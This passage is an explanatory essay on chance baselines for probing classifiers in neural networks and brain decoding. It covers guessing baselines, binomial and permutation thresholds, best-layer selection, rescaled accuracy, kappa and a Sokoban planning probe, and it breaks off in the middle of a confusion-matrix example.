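# Chance Baselines for Multi-Class Probes and What Accuracy Near 1/n Means

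## What a probe's accuracy is compared with

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activity of a system, usually a neural network or a brain, to predict a property they have labelled in advance. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a review or the kind of picture a person is looking at. Training the probe does not change the system. If the probe predicts the property well on fresh examples, researchers often conclude that the system represents it. They usually support this conclusion by comparing the probe's accuracy with the accuracy of guessing, which they most often take to be 1/n when there are n possible answers.

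Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure a network at many points without disturbing it. Neuroscientists call a similar procedure decoding. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review that sets out the general framework for these experiments, asks whether a probe's score of 87.8 would be high or low. The score can't be judged alone because it depends on the probe, the labelled examples, the system under study and the data used to train that system.

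### Training and testing a probe

To train a linear probe on a language model, researchers feed the model examples with known labels and record the activity at some layer for each one as a list of numbers, h. The probe turns h into n scores, one per class, each a weighted sum of the activity values plus a constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into n probabilities that add up to one. The output is softmax(Wh + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants. Training adjusts only W and b, not the model, so that the correct class gets a high probability on the training examples. Probes of brain recordings work the same way, except that h holds measurements from electrodes or small volumes of tissue.

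An n-way probe assigns a probability to each of n mutually exclusive classes and predicts the class with the highest probability. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the labels. It doesn't depend on confidence, so in a three-class problem a correct prediction at probability 0.34 counts as much as one at 0.99.

The test examples have to be separate from the training examples. A recording may contain thousands of values per example, and a classifier with a weight for each value can fit chance patterns in the training set. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a decoder can reach high accuracy on its training data even when the activity holds no information about the stimulus.

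How separate the test data must be from the training data depends on the conclusion researchers want to draw. Suppose they train a decoder to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, then test it on new recordings of neural responses to the same two photographs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas expect this to work even with activity from the retina, where any two images produce distinct patterns. Success there would show only that the retina carries image information, which was already known. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, the test set needs cats and dogs that were not in the training set.

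### The accuracy of guessing

The simplest comparison is with a guesser that ignores the activity altogether. Let pᵢ be the frequency of class i among the test examples, and let qᵢ be the frequency with which the guesser names class i. Because the guesses have nothing to do with the input, the two are independent, and the chance that an example belongs to class i and also gets the guess i is pᵢ × qᵢ. A guess is correct if this happens for any class, so the expected accuracy is the sum over all classes:

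expected accuracy = Σ pᵢqᵢ

Everything that goes by the name of "chance" in this sense is a choice of q.

Uniform chance is the accuracy of a guesser that names every class equally often. Each qᵢ is then 1/n, and because the class frequencies pᵢ add up to one, the sum Σ pᵢqᵢ is 1/n however unequal the classes are. The majority baseline is the accuracy of always naming the most common class. One q is then 1 and the others are 0, so the sum is max pᵢ. Frequency-matched guessing names each class as often as it occurs, so qᵢ equals pᵢ and the sum is Σ pᵢ².

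Three classes with frequencies 0.53, 0.25 and 0.22 give three different answers:

| Way of guessing | Calculation | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | (0.53 + 0.25 + 0.22) / 3 | 33.3% |
| Always the commonest class | 0.53 | 53% |
| In proportion to frequency | 0.53² + 0.25² + 0.22² | 39.2% |

A probe that scores 45% on these classes is almost 12 points above uniform chance but 8 points below a rule that needs no probe.

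The majority baseline is always at least as high as frequency-matched guessing, which is always at least as high as 1/n. The expected accuracy of blind guessing, Σ pᵢqᵢ, is an average of the class frequencies pᵢ weighted by the guessing frequencies qᵢ, so it can't exceed the largest class frequency, which is the majority baseline. Frequency-matched guessing can't fall below 1/n because Σ pᵢ² equals 1/n plus the sum of the squared deviations of the class frequencies from 1/n. When the classes are equally frequent, the deviations are zero and all three baselines are equal. Other ways of guessing can do worse than 1/n. In the example, always guessing the rarest class gives an accuracy of 22%.

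The same calculation was used much earlier to study agreement between human annotators, with a second annotator in place of the guesser. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), describe a case in which 95% of utterances are statements and 5% are requests for information. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the utterances, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. They also point out that adding categories that never occur lowers uniform chance, a weakness that applies to probes too. Adding an empty fourth class to the three-class example above would lower uniform chance from 33.3% to 25% but leave the majority baseline at 53% and frequency-matched guessing at 39.2%.

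When the activity contains no information about the classes, a probe's accuracy depends on how it guesses. *Probing with Noise* (Klubička and Kelleher, 2022) uses two blind comparisons for this reason. One replaces the probe's answers with random ones. The other trains the probe on random vectors, from which it can learn only how common each class is. A softmax probe trained on such vectors does best in training by giving every example the same probabilities, equal to the class frequencies. Its top answer is then always the most common class, so its accuracy drifts towards the majority baseline. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example has the expected accuracy of frequency-matched guessing, because on pure noise the nearest example is arbitrary. Neither classifier's accuracy would settle at 1/n if the classes were unequal in size.

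Whether a classifier beats chance can depend on the baseline. Schlottmann (1989), in *A BASIC program for classification analysis using proportional and maximum chance estimates*, made up data for 314 people in three groups: 30 with an organic brain syndrome, 75 psychiatric patients and 209 normal controls. The classifier puts 200 of them, or 63.7%, in the right group. Guessing each group in proportion to its size would get 50.9% right, and the classifier does significantly better than that (z = 4.53). But calling everybody normal would get 66.6% right, which is more than the classifier does (z = −1.08).

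Schlottmann's confusion matrix, a table of true groups against predicted groups, shows that the classifier identified 20 of the 30 people with a brain syndrome and wrongly gave that label to only 49 of the other 284. The majority rule finds none of the 30. The formula can also be applied to the classifier's own prediction frequencies. It named the three groups 69, 67 and 178 times, and a blind guesser with those frequencies would have an expected accuracy of 44.9%. The classifier's answers clearly depend on its input, even though they are less accurate overall than always naming the largest group. Failing to beat the majority baseline is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a probe found nothing, and beating 1/n is also weaker evidence than it seems that it found something.

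### Decodable, computed, used

Even when a probe beats every form of blind guessing, researchers can mean different things by saying that they found a representation. They may mean that the property can be decoded from the activity, that the system computed something not apparent on the surface of its input, or that the system uses the information to produce its behaviour.

Accuracy bears directly on whether a given kind of probe can decode a property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists testing for decodability among the appropriate uses of probing, but warns that low accuracy does not show that a property is absent, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. Decodability is also a matter of degree. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that decoding the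 same information may take very different amounts of training data, or a much more complex classifier. With brain recordings, scores above chance but far from perfect are also ambiguous, because the errors may come from noisy measurement or from the way the brain codes the property, and Kriegeskorte and Douglas say that the two are hard to tell apart.

Whether the system computed anything is harder to determine. A network's activity is a function of its input, and by the data-processing inequality, processing can lose information about a property but cannot add any. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this to language models, concluding that the activity a sentence produces holds no more information about its grammar than the sentence does. They suggested that probing for linguistic properties may, in a certain sense,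 not be well grounded.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the theorem but reject the conclusion drawn from it. By the theorem's measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the plain text, because the theorem sets no limit on the work needed to extract it. But a reader without the key learns nothing from the encrypted version. Alain and Bengio similarly compare a photograph of a lion with the same image file printed as raw code. Only the photograph could be understood quickly enough to help anyone. A network can therefore do useful work by putting information into a form that a simple classifier can use.

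This seems right to me as an account of what "computed" can reasonably mean, but it has a price.

Researchers need to compare a probe's accuracy on a model's activations with the accuracy of the same kind of probe trained on a simple description of the input.

Subtracting the accuracy of a probe on word identity from that of a probe on the network's activity can still mislead. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Since most words are unambiguous, a probe on that representation would score below a probe on word identity, and the difference would be negative even though the representation contains information from context. They propose giving one probe both the input description and the activity, giving another the input description alone, and taking the difference between their scores.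 This difference measures only what the activity adds to the input description.

No accuracy, however high, shows that the system uses the information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) has a striking case.

The model had to pick one value from about 50 candidates. On trials where it answered wrongly, a linear probe on its final layer still predicted the correct value 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the uniform chance rate of about 2%. The final layer therefore often contained information about the correct value that the model's output did not reflect.

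To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to intervene on the model's activity. Belinkov describes experiments by Elazar and colleagues, who repeatedly trained linear probes for a property such as part of speech, removed the directions those probes relied on, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. Removing a property that probes decoded accurately did not reliably cause a large loss. Giulianelli and colleagues instead used a probe to adjust a model's activity, which improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, and they concluded that probes can find features that a model uses. The two results are compatible because only some decodable properties matter to the model, and a probe's accuracy does not show which ones. Removal can also miss information that a model uses. Barez and colleagues caution that a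 model may keep its performance because it holds a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Inspecting a probe's weights does not reliably show which features the model uses to produce its answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe into finer features of the model's activity and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe need not be those that drive the model's answers. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction. According to *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018), decoding shows that information is present in a brain region, while "representing" also implies that the information serves to inform downstream regions.

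Decodability is enough for some purposes. For example, a monitor that flags dangerous behaviour from a model's activity needs only a reliable signal. Barez and colleagues defend using probes this way but deny that probes explain how the model works.

### Baselines beyond blind guessing

The remaining baselines each change only one part of the experiment. A permutation baseline repeats the whole analysis many times with shuffled labels, which gives the spread of accuracies expected by chance on a test set of limited size. An untrained-network baseline applies the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights, which measures how much of the score doesn't depend on what the network learned. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels but assigns each word type a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy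 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

An input-only baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that is given a simple description of the input but none of the system's internal activity. It is the most relevant baseline for judging whether the system computed anything. Belinkov recommends using lower bounds and also an upper bound, such as the score of a model trained specifically to predict the property from the full input. The headroom is the gap between the input-only baseline and the best accuracy possible from the full input. When the headroom is small, even a perfect representation could beat the baseline by only a few points.

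## How far guessing strays from 25% on a small test set

Guessing among four equally likely answers is right 25% of the time in the long run, but scores on a short test vary widely. With 18 questions, a guesser most often gets four or five right, yet about one guesser in seven gets at least seven right, a score of 39% or higher. A four-way probe that scores 39% on 18 examples may therefore be no better than guessing.

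Nagels-Coune, Riecke and colleagues (2021) had to allow for this in *See, Hear, or Feel*, which tested a brain-computer interface meant for people who can neither move nor speak. It uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which measures changes in blood oxygen near the brain's surface with light. Six healthy volunteers answered four-choice questions about themselves, such as which country they were born in. The options came up one after another for ten seconds each, and the volunteers imagined drawing something during the option they wanted to choose. The researchers compared the recorded signal with four model curves, one for each option, and took the option whose curve fit best as the answer.

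Each volunteer answered six questions a day for three days. With four usable trials per question, the researchers had 72 answers per volunteer when they decoded each trial separately, and 18 when they analysed each question's four trials jointly. They judged scores against 33.3% for the 72 answers and 44.4% for the 18, instead of 25%. The arithmetic of guessing is the same as for a four-way probe, although they didn't train a probe on the answers.

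### Deriving the threshold

Let N be the number of test examples and n the number of classes, and suppose that every guess is right with probability 1/n, independently of the others. One particular sequence of k right and N − k wrong guesses then has probability (1/n)ᵏ × (1 − 1/n)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The number of such sequences is C(N, k), the number of ways to choose k items out of N. Multiplying the two gives the probability of exactly k correct answers, and adding up the results from some score z to N gives the probability of scoring at least z:

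P(at least z correct) = Σ C(N, k) × (1/n)ᵏ × (1 − 1/n)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = z to k = N

The binomial threshold at the 5% level is the smallest z for which this probability is no more than 0.05.

A guesser can get exactly eight of the 18 jointly analysed answers right in 43,758 ways, with a combined probability of 3.8%. The probability of getting nine or more right is 1.9%, so a guesser gets at least eight right 5.7% of the time. This is just above 5%, so the threshold at the 5% level is nine of 18, or 50%. Because scores are whole numbers, no threshold corresponds to exactly 5%.

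The standard deviation of a guesser's accuracy is the square root of (1/n)(1 − 1/n)/N for n classes and N test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples. With four classes, it is 10.2 percentage points for 18 examples, 5.1 for 72, 3.1 for 200 and 0.4 for 10,000. At 10,000 examples, the 5% threshold falls to about 25.7%. Luck in the test set is therefore a plausible explanation for small margins above chance in most brain recordings, but rarely in language-model probes with thousands of independent test words.

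### A threshold one answer too low

Nagels-Coune and colleagues counted 24 of 72 correct answers, or 8 of 18, as significant at the 5% level. They also broke the results down by day and by whether the volunteer saw, heard or felt the cues, which left 24 single-trial or six joint answers per score. In all four cases the formula puts the threshold one answer higher than theirs:

| Answers per score | Cut-off in the study | Probability that a guesser reaches it | Correct answers needed |
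|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 24 (33.3%) | 7.0% | 25 (34.7%) |
| 24 | 10 (41.7%) | 5.5% | 11 (45.8%) |
| 18 | 8 (44.4%) | 5.7% | 9 (50.0%) |
| 6 | 3 (50.0%) | 16.9% | 4 (66.7%) |

The error probably comes from the inverse binomial function in statistical software. According to MathWorks' documentation for *binoinv*, the MATLAB version, the function returns the smallest whole number x for which the probability of x or fewer successes is at least the value the user enters. With 18 questions, the probability of seven or fewer correct guesses is 94.3% and that of eight or fewer is 98.1%, so entering 95% returns eight. Guessers score above eight less than 5% of the time, so a score must exceed the returned value to be significant, but all four cut-offs in the table equal the returned values.

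*Exceeding chance level by chance* (Combrisson and Jerbi, 2015), an influential paper on these thresholds, has the same ambiguity. The text states that accuracy has to exceed the threshold, but the caption of the reference table describes the same values as minimal rates for significance. A reader who followed the caption would accept 40% as significant on 20 examples with four classes, a score that guessers reach 10% of the time. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* (Mari, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses the same function and states that accuracy must exceed the function's result.

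The mistake does not affect the main fNIRS result. The lowest individual scores were 34 of 72 and 13 of 18, and a guesser would reach each less than once in 10,000 attempts. The mistake matters more for the breakdown into six joint answers, where the authors counted scores that "reached or surpassed" 50%. Their published means and standard deviations imply that four of the 36 scores were exactly three out of six, which a guesser would match or beat about one time in six.

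The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which is doubtful for the 72 single trials. The four trials of a question share one correct answer, so if a slow drift in the signal resembled the curve for that answer, the decoder could get all four right. This is less of a concern for the 18 joint answers, but 25% is still the right success rate for guessing only if the decoder picks all four options equally often or the correct answers are spread evenly across them. The volunteers' biographies determined which options were correct.

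### Classifiers trained on noise

Combrisson and Jerbi measured how far accuracy can stray from chance when there is nothing to decode. They generated 100 sets of random numbers, divided each arbitrarily into two or four classes, and trained three common types of classifier on them. They measured accuracy with tenfold cross-validation, which splits the examples into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. With fewer than 100 examples, some sets gave accuracies as high as 70% for two classes and 50% for four. The accuracies moved towards 50% and 25% as the number of examples rose to 500.

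Accuracy strayed from chance to a similar degree with all three types of classifier. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on every example except the one it tests, gave a wider spread than ten folds. Repeating the cross-validation 20 times with new splits hardly narrowed the spread, because new splits average out the luck of how the examples were divided but keep any accidental match between the noise and the labels in the sample. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) found in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* that small samples can also push cross-validated accuracy below 1/n.

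Real brain activity has more structure than random numbers, so Combrisson and Jerbi repeated the exercise on recordings from four people in a brain scanner and from electrodes implanted in four epilepsy patients. They used only the activity before each stimulus, which could not yet carry information about it. Accuracy strayed from the chance levels of 50% and 25% much as it had with artificial noise, and the binomial thresholds followed the trend well.

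Many neuroscientists now call such a threshold the "chance level", which can cause a different mistake. Mari and colleagues trained a classifier on brain recordings from 62 people to tell whether a person was looking at a pained or a neutral face. They then tested it on new recordings taken from 27 of these people at least six weeks later. Its average accuracy was 52.8%, which Mari and colleagues reported as significantly lower than chance, but by "chance" they meant the 5% threshold for a single person, which averaged 57.3%.

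That threshold is far too strict for an average of 27 people, because lucky and unlucky scores largely cancel out. The individual accuracies had a standard deviation of 4.0 points, so the standard error of their mean is 4.0/√27, or about 0.8 points. This puts the average of 52.8% 3.7 standard errors above 50%. The classifier seems to have picked up something about the faces, even though only three of the 27 people individually passed the threshold and the effect is too small to be useful. That may have been something specific to the photographs, since the participants repeated the same experiment. For pained and neutral scenes, the average was 50.3%, about what guessing would give. NIMH's *MVPA 7*, slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health, treats the significance of one person's score and that of a group average as separate problems for this reason.

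### Permutation tests

Cross-validation violates the binomial formula's assumption that errors are independent. Each example helps train the classifiers tested on the other examples, so errors tend to occur together. A permutation test avoids the assumption by measuring the spread directly on the data.

Researchers can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole analysis, including training, many times. If b of B shuffles do at least as well as the true labels, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). A result that beats all of 99 shuffles has a p-value of 0.01. Shuffling preserves the number of examples in each class, so the distribution of shuffled accuracies accounts for unequal classes, and its centre can be well above 1/n.

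How much the two methods differ depends on the data. Combrisson and Jerbi found that, on artificial noise, 10,000 shuffles gave thresholds close to the binomial ones, only slightly stricter for small samples. They also cite Noirhomme and colleagues, who found the binomial formula unreliable for cross-validation with fewer than about 100 examples.

*From pronounced to imagined* (Alonso-Vázquez, Mendoza-Montoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap between binomial and permutation thresholds. The researchers recorded electrical activity at the scalp (EEG) while 24 people imagined saying five Spanish words, then trained a small neural network to recognise the word. They set the permutation threshold by shuffling the training labels 500 times, retraining the network each time and scoring it on the true test labels. For 200 examples of five words, the 5% threshold was 24.5% by the binomial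 formula and 26.05% by permutation. For 80 examples of two words, the thresholds were 58.75% and 64.10%, a difference of about four correct answers. One participant who scored 62% on a pair of words would pass the binomial threshold but not the permutation threshold. The researchers used the stricter thresholds.

Some results are high enough that the choice of test hardly matters. *Electroencephalogram-based decoding cognitive states using convolutional neural network* reports an average accuracy of 40% on a five-way task, where uniform chance is 20% and the upper limit from 1,000 shuffles was 25%. The NIMH slides recommend the binomial test when there is no cross-validation and the permutation test when there is. By that rule, the binomial test suits a language-model probe with a fixed test set, balanced classes and independent examples.

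### What to shuffle together

A permutation test is only valid if the shuffled data keep every regularity of the experiment except the one in question. In the fNIRS study, the four trials of a question have the same correct answer, so a shuffle should move them as a unit. Shuffling them separately would treat them as four independent pieces of evidence and make the spread too narrow. (Random labels by word type, as in a control task, serve a different purpose.)

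The choice of shuffle can change whether a result appears to beat chance when an experiment consists of blocks with different mixtures of classes. Madishetty (2026), in *CIPHER*, trained classifiers to recognise speech sounds from the EEG of people listening to them. On some trials, the experimenters had also stimulated the lip or tongue area of the listener's motor cortex with magnetic pulses. There were 11 sounds, so uniform chance is 1/11, or 9.1%. One set of EEG features, based on the brain's average response to a sound, gave 11.7% accuracy on people outside the training set, more than a quarter above uniform chance in relative terms.

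Madishetty then shuffled the labels 50 times for each held-out person, but only within the stimulation blocks. Accuracy averaged 12.8% with the shuffled labels, higher than with the true labels. The p-value of 0.706 equals 36/51, which corresponds to 35 of 50 shuffles scoring at least as high as the true labels. A second description of the signal gave 18.0% accuracy, almost twice uniform chance, but its shuffled average was 17.6% (p = 0.529).

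Accuracy on labels shuffled in this way can exceed 1/11 because the experiment partly tied the place of stimulation to the sounds people heard. Shuffling within blocks keeps each block's mixture of sounds. If the pulses leave traces in the EEG, a classifier can learn to recognise the block and predict a sound that is common in it, without any information about what the person heard. Unequal frequencies of the 11 sounds would also raise the baseline. Shuffling across the whole experiment would have broken the link between blocks and sounds and probably given a lower baseline, so the 11.7% might have been mistaken for speech decoding.

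Madishetty calls the results cautionary but also takes them to confirm that the accuracies are not an artefact of label structure within blocks. The test can't support this second conclusion, because if shuffled labels do as well as the true ones, it gives no evidence that the classifier used the sounds at all. The test also doesn't cover the paper's main result, an error rate of 67.1% on the sounds in real words, which Madishetty compares with 90.9% for uniform guessing.

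On trials without stimulation, the first description of the signal gave 10.4% accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.8% to 12.2%. That interval includes the chance level of 9.1%, although Madishetty describes the result as well above chance. The second description gave 12.9%, with an interval of 11.4% to 14.4%. This is stronger evidence that the signal carries information about the sounds, although unequal class frequencies could still account for some of the margin over chance.

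### Picking the best layer

Everything so far concerns a single score, but researchers often train a probe on every layer of a network and report the best score. Suppose a language model has 32 layers, none with any information about a four-way property, and the test set has 200 examples, 50 per class. For one layer, the binomial threshold is 61 correct answers, or 30.5%, and a guesser gets at least that many right slightly less than 5% of the time.

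Let F(x) be the probability that one guesser gets at most x answers right. If m layers behave like independent guessers, the probability that all of them get at most x right is F(x) multiplied by itself m times, or F(x)ᵐ. The probability that the best layer gets at least z right is therefore 1 − F(z − 1)ᵐ. With 200 examples and four classes, this gives:

| Independent layers | Expected accuracy of the best layer | Probability that some layer reaches 61 of 200 |
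|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | about 5% |
| 8 | 29.4% | 31% |
| 32 | 31.5% | 77% |

With 32 layers, the best one would usually look significant even if every probe were guessing. To keep the risk of a false positive at 5%, the best layer would have to get 70 answers right, or 35%.

Yauney and Mimno proposed a baseline of this kind in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024). In-context learning means giving a language model a few worked examples in its prompt instead of training it further. Accuracy can vary greatly with the wording of the prompt, so researchers try many prompts on a small dataset, and some report only the best score. Yauney and Mimno compare that score with the expected maximum accuracy of the same number of random classifiers. They note that the baseline applies to any classification experiment that reuses its evaluation data, which includes choosing among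 probes.

The correction requires knowing the number of attempts. In a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference, Yauney and Mimno found six that used several prompts. Three of the 20 stated that they reported the maximum, but only one of these gave the number of times the validation set was used, so readers of the other two could not work out the right baseline.

Real layers are not independent. In most language models, each layer adds its output to its input, so neighbouring layers have similar activations. Probes trained on them with the same labels will often be right and wrong on the same examples. If all 32 layers were identical, every probe would give the same answers, and the best would have an expected accuracy of 25%. For real layers that carry no information about the labels, the expected best accuracy should be between 25% and 31.5%, depending on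 how similar the layers are. The table's baseline may therefore be too strict.

A permutation test can take the similarity between layers into account. Researchers shuffle the labels once, train a probe on every layer with those shuffled labels, and record only the highest accuracy. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of the best score under guessing. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the layers look more independent than they are. *Spatial frequency supports the emergence of categorical representations in visual cortex*, a study of how people perceive natural scenes, applies this kind of correction to time points instead of layers. The study decoded brain activity at many time points, shuffled the labels 1,000 times for each participant, and corrected the p-values with the maximum accuracy across all the tests.

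Choosing input features and classifier settings has the same effect as choosing layers. Mari and colleagues added features one at a time, up to 100, and kept the set with the best cross-validated accuracy. They then chose classifier settings the same way, from up to 10,000 combinations. The final cross-validated accuracy was 67% for pained and neutral faces and 61% for scenes. On new recordings, it fell to 52.8% and 50.3%. The weeks between the sessions may explain some of the drop, but a search this large would inflate cross-validated accuracy even if nothing about the participants had changed.

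*Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Kassraian-Fard, Matthis and colleagues, 2016) recommends nested cross-validation when there is too little data to set some aside. An inner round of cross-validation, within the training portion only, selects the features and settings. The outer round then measures accuracy on examples that were not used in the selection. With more data, researchers can choose the layer on a validation set and score that one layer once on a separate test set. The single-layer threshold of 61 out of 200 is then correct again, however many layers they tried. Yauney and Mimno suggest leaving the test set unused for now if the best result on the validation set does not beat the expected maximum of random guessing.

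## Classes of different number and size in sentence embeddings and Sokoban

Researchers often compare accuracies across tasks, for example to argue that a network represents a sentence's tense better than its grammatical structure. The tasks may differ in how many classes they have and how common each class is. An accuracy of 60% is modest with two equally common classes but would be impressive with 1,000.

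*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduces ten probing tasks for sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network produces to summarise a sentence. Six of the tasks have two classes, and the other four have 6, 8, 20 and 1,000. Each task has 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences from a corpus of books. Luck in the test set therefore moves an accuracy by only about half a point, but comparing one task with another is hard.

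### Rescaling accuracy

A common solution is to express accuracy as a share of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. If a is the accuracy and b the baseline,

rescaled accuracy = (a − b) / (1 − b)

The result is 0 at the baseline, 1 for a perfect probe and negative for a probe that does worse than the baseline. The formula follows from a simple model in which the probe identifies the correct class for a share s of the examples and guesses blindly on the rest, where it is right with probability b. Its accuracy is then a = s + (1 − s)b, and solving for s gives the formula.

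With uniform chance as the baseline, 60% on two classes, 40% on four and 28% on ten all rescale to 20%, because 0.10/0.50, 0.15/0.75 and 0.18/0.90 are equal. Although the rescaled scores are equal, the ten-way probe has the lowest accuracy and is the furthest above chance, both in percentage points (18, against 10 and 15) and as a multiple of chance (2.8 times, against 1.2 and 1.6). The model behind the formula need not be true of any of these probes. For example, a ten-way probe could also reach 28% by narrowing every example down to three or four classes and guessing among them.

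Conneau and colleagues probed several encoders, including a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and was trained to translate English into French. The table lists this network's accuracy on all ten tasks, from highest to lowest, along with the accuracy rescaled against the majority baseline.

| What the probe predicts | Classes | 1/n | Majority baseline | Accuracy | Rescaled |
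|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject singular or plural | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 90.3% | 80.6% |
| Tense of the main verb | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 89.5% | 79.0% |
| Object singular or plural | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 20 | 5% | 5.0% | 81.9% | 80.9% |
| Sentence length, in bands | 6 | 16.7% | 20.0% | 80.1% | 75.1% |
| Two clauses in original order or swapped | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 50.8% |
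| Two adjacent words in original order or swapped | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 73.7% | 47.4% |
| One word replaced or none | 2 | 50% | 50.0% | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Depth of the parse tree | 8 | 12.5% | 17.9% | 51.7% | 41.2% |

Rescaling moves the 1,000-word task from ninth place to sixth, above three two-class tasks whose raw accuracies are about 15 to 17 points higher. The top-level phrase task moves from fourth place to first, but its 0.3-point lead over subject number is too small to be meaningful with 10,000 test sentences. Tree depth stays last, though its gap to the next task shrinks from about 7 points to about 5, while its gap to the 1,000-word task grows from less than 7 points to 17.

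### Which baseline to subtract

Conneau and colleagues describe all ten datasets as balanced, with equally many sentences per class, but three of the majority baselines are too high for balanced classes. If the six length bands were equally common, always guessing the same one would score 16.7%, but the majority baseline is 20.0%. In the 1,000-word task, the majority baseline of 0.5% means that the most common word accounts for about 50 of the 10,000 test sentences, instead of the ten in a balanced set.

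The difference matters most for tree depth. Long sentences tend to have deep parse trees, so the researchers sampled sentences in a way meant to break that link. A classifier that then tried to predict depth from sentence length alone scored 18.1%. This is close to the majority baseline of 17.9%, so there is no sign that length still helps predict depth. Comparing the score with uniform chance, 12.5%, would instead suggest that the sampling had failed.

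The formula also works with stronger baselines, which can change the ranking far more than the number of classes does. Conneau and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the plain average of each sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order. This input-only baseline scores 89.1% on tense, and the translation encoder scores 89.5%. With this baseline, the encoder's rescaled accuracy on tense falls from 79.0% to about 4%, while its rescaled accuracy on tree depth, where the word average scores 37.1%, is still 23%. A probe can do well on tense without finding the main verb, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense is also the most common tense in the sentence.

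Dividing by 1 − b assumes that a perfect score is possible. It probably isn't on the replaced-word task, because some replacements produce a good sentence. Human judges got 81.2% right. If that replaces 100% as the upper limit, the encoder covers 74% of the distance from baseline to limit instead of 46%, which is again well above its result on the 1,000-word task.

Such limits also need checking, since the encoder's 89.5% on tense is above the 85.0% limit Conneau and colleagues set. They chose that limit because one of them checked 200 test sentences and found that the automatic parser had labelled that share correctly. The estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and a probe trained on the parser's labels can also learn to reproduce its mistakes. I would use the rescaled figures to spot differences that come only from the number of classes, not to rank tasks a few points apart.

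### Cohen's kappa

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced his kappa coefficient in 1960 to measure agreement between two annotators. It uses the same formula, with Σ pᵢqᵢ as the baseline. For a probe, the true labels take the place of one annotator and the predictions the other, so the baseline is the expected accuracy of a blind guesser who names each class as often as the probe does.

If all classes are equally common, this sum is 1/n however often the probe predicts each class, so kappa equals accuracy rescaled against uniform chance. With unequal classes, the two can differ widely. In Schlottmann's invented example of 314 people in three diagnostic groups, accuracy is 63.7%. That rescales to 46% against uniform chance, 26% against frequency-matched guessing and −9% against the majority baseline, while kappa is 0.34.

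Kappa better measures whether the predictions depend on the activity at all, because any guesser that ignores the activity has an expected kappa of zero, even one that always names the largest class. Rescaling against the majority baseline measures how much a probe improves on a constant answer, which is a more practical quantity.

Kappa still depends on how common the classes are. A two-class probe that gets 90% of each class right has a kappa of 0.80 when the classes are equally common. If one class makes up 95% of the examples, kappa drops to 0.43, even though the probe still gets 90% of each class right. Comparing kappas between datasets with different class frequencies can therefore mislead, much as comparing accuracies can.

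### Probing a Sokoban player for its future moves

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around walls and onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, which is why researchers use the game to study planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether a neural network that plays Sokoban plans its route in advance. The network learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules or a search procedure, and solves 97.3% of new levels.

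They trained probes to predict what the agent would later do on each square of the 8×8 board. For "agent approach direction", the classes UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT give the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, and NEVER means the agent won't step there again before the level ends. For "box push direction", the four directions give the direction of the next push of a box off the square, and NEVER means no such push will happen. The researchers could assign the labels only after the level had ended.

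The network has three layers, each with 32 activity values per square. A 1×1 probe reads the 32 values for the square it classifies and has 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A 3×3 probe also reads the eight surrounding squares and has 1,440 weights. Bush and colleagues tested the probes on about 25,700 positions from 1,000 levels. As an input-only baseline, they trained probes of the same two sizes on the raw observation, which records whether each square holds a wall, a box, a target, the agent or some combination of these.

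The agent never revisits most squares, so NEVER is by far the most common label. Bush and colleagues said they reported macro F1 instead of accuracy for this reason.

### Precision, recall and averages over classes

An invented example with 100 squares and three classes shows how the alternatives to accuracy work. The rows of this confusion matrix are true classes and the columns are predictions.

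| True class | Predicted NEVER | Predicted LEFT | Predicted RIGHT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEVER | 78 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| LEFT | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| RIGHT | 6 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

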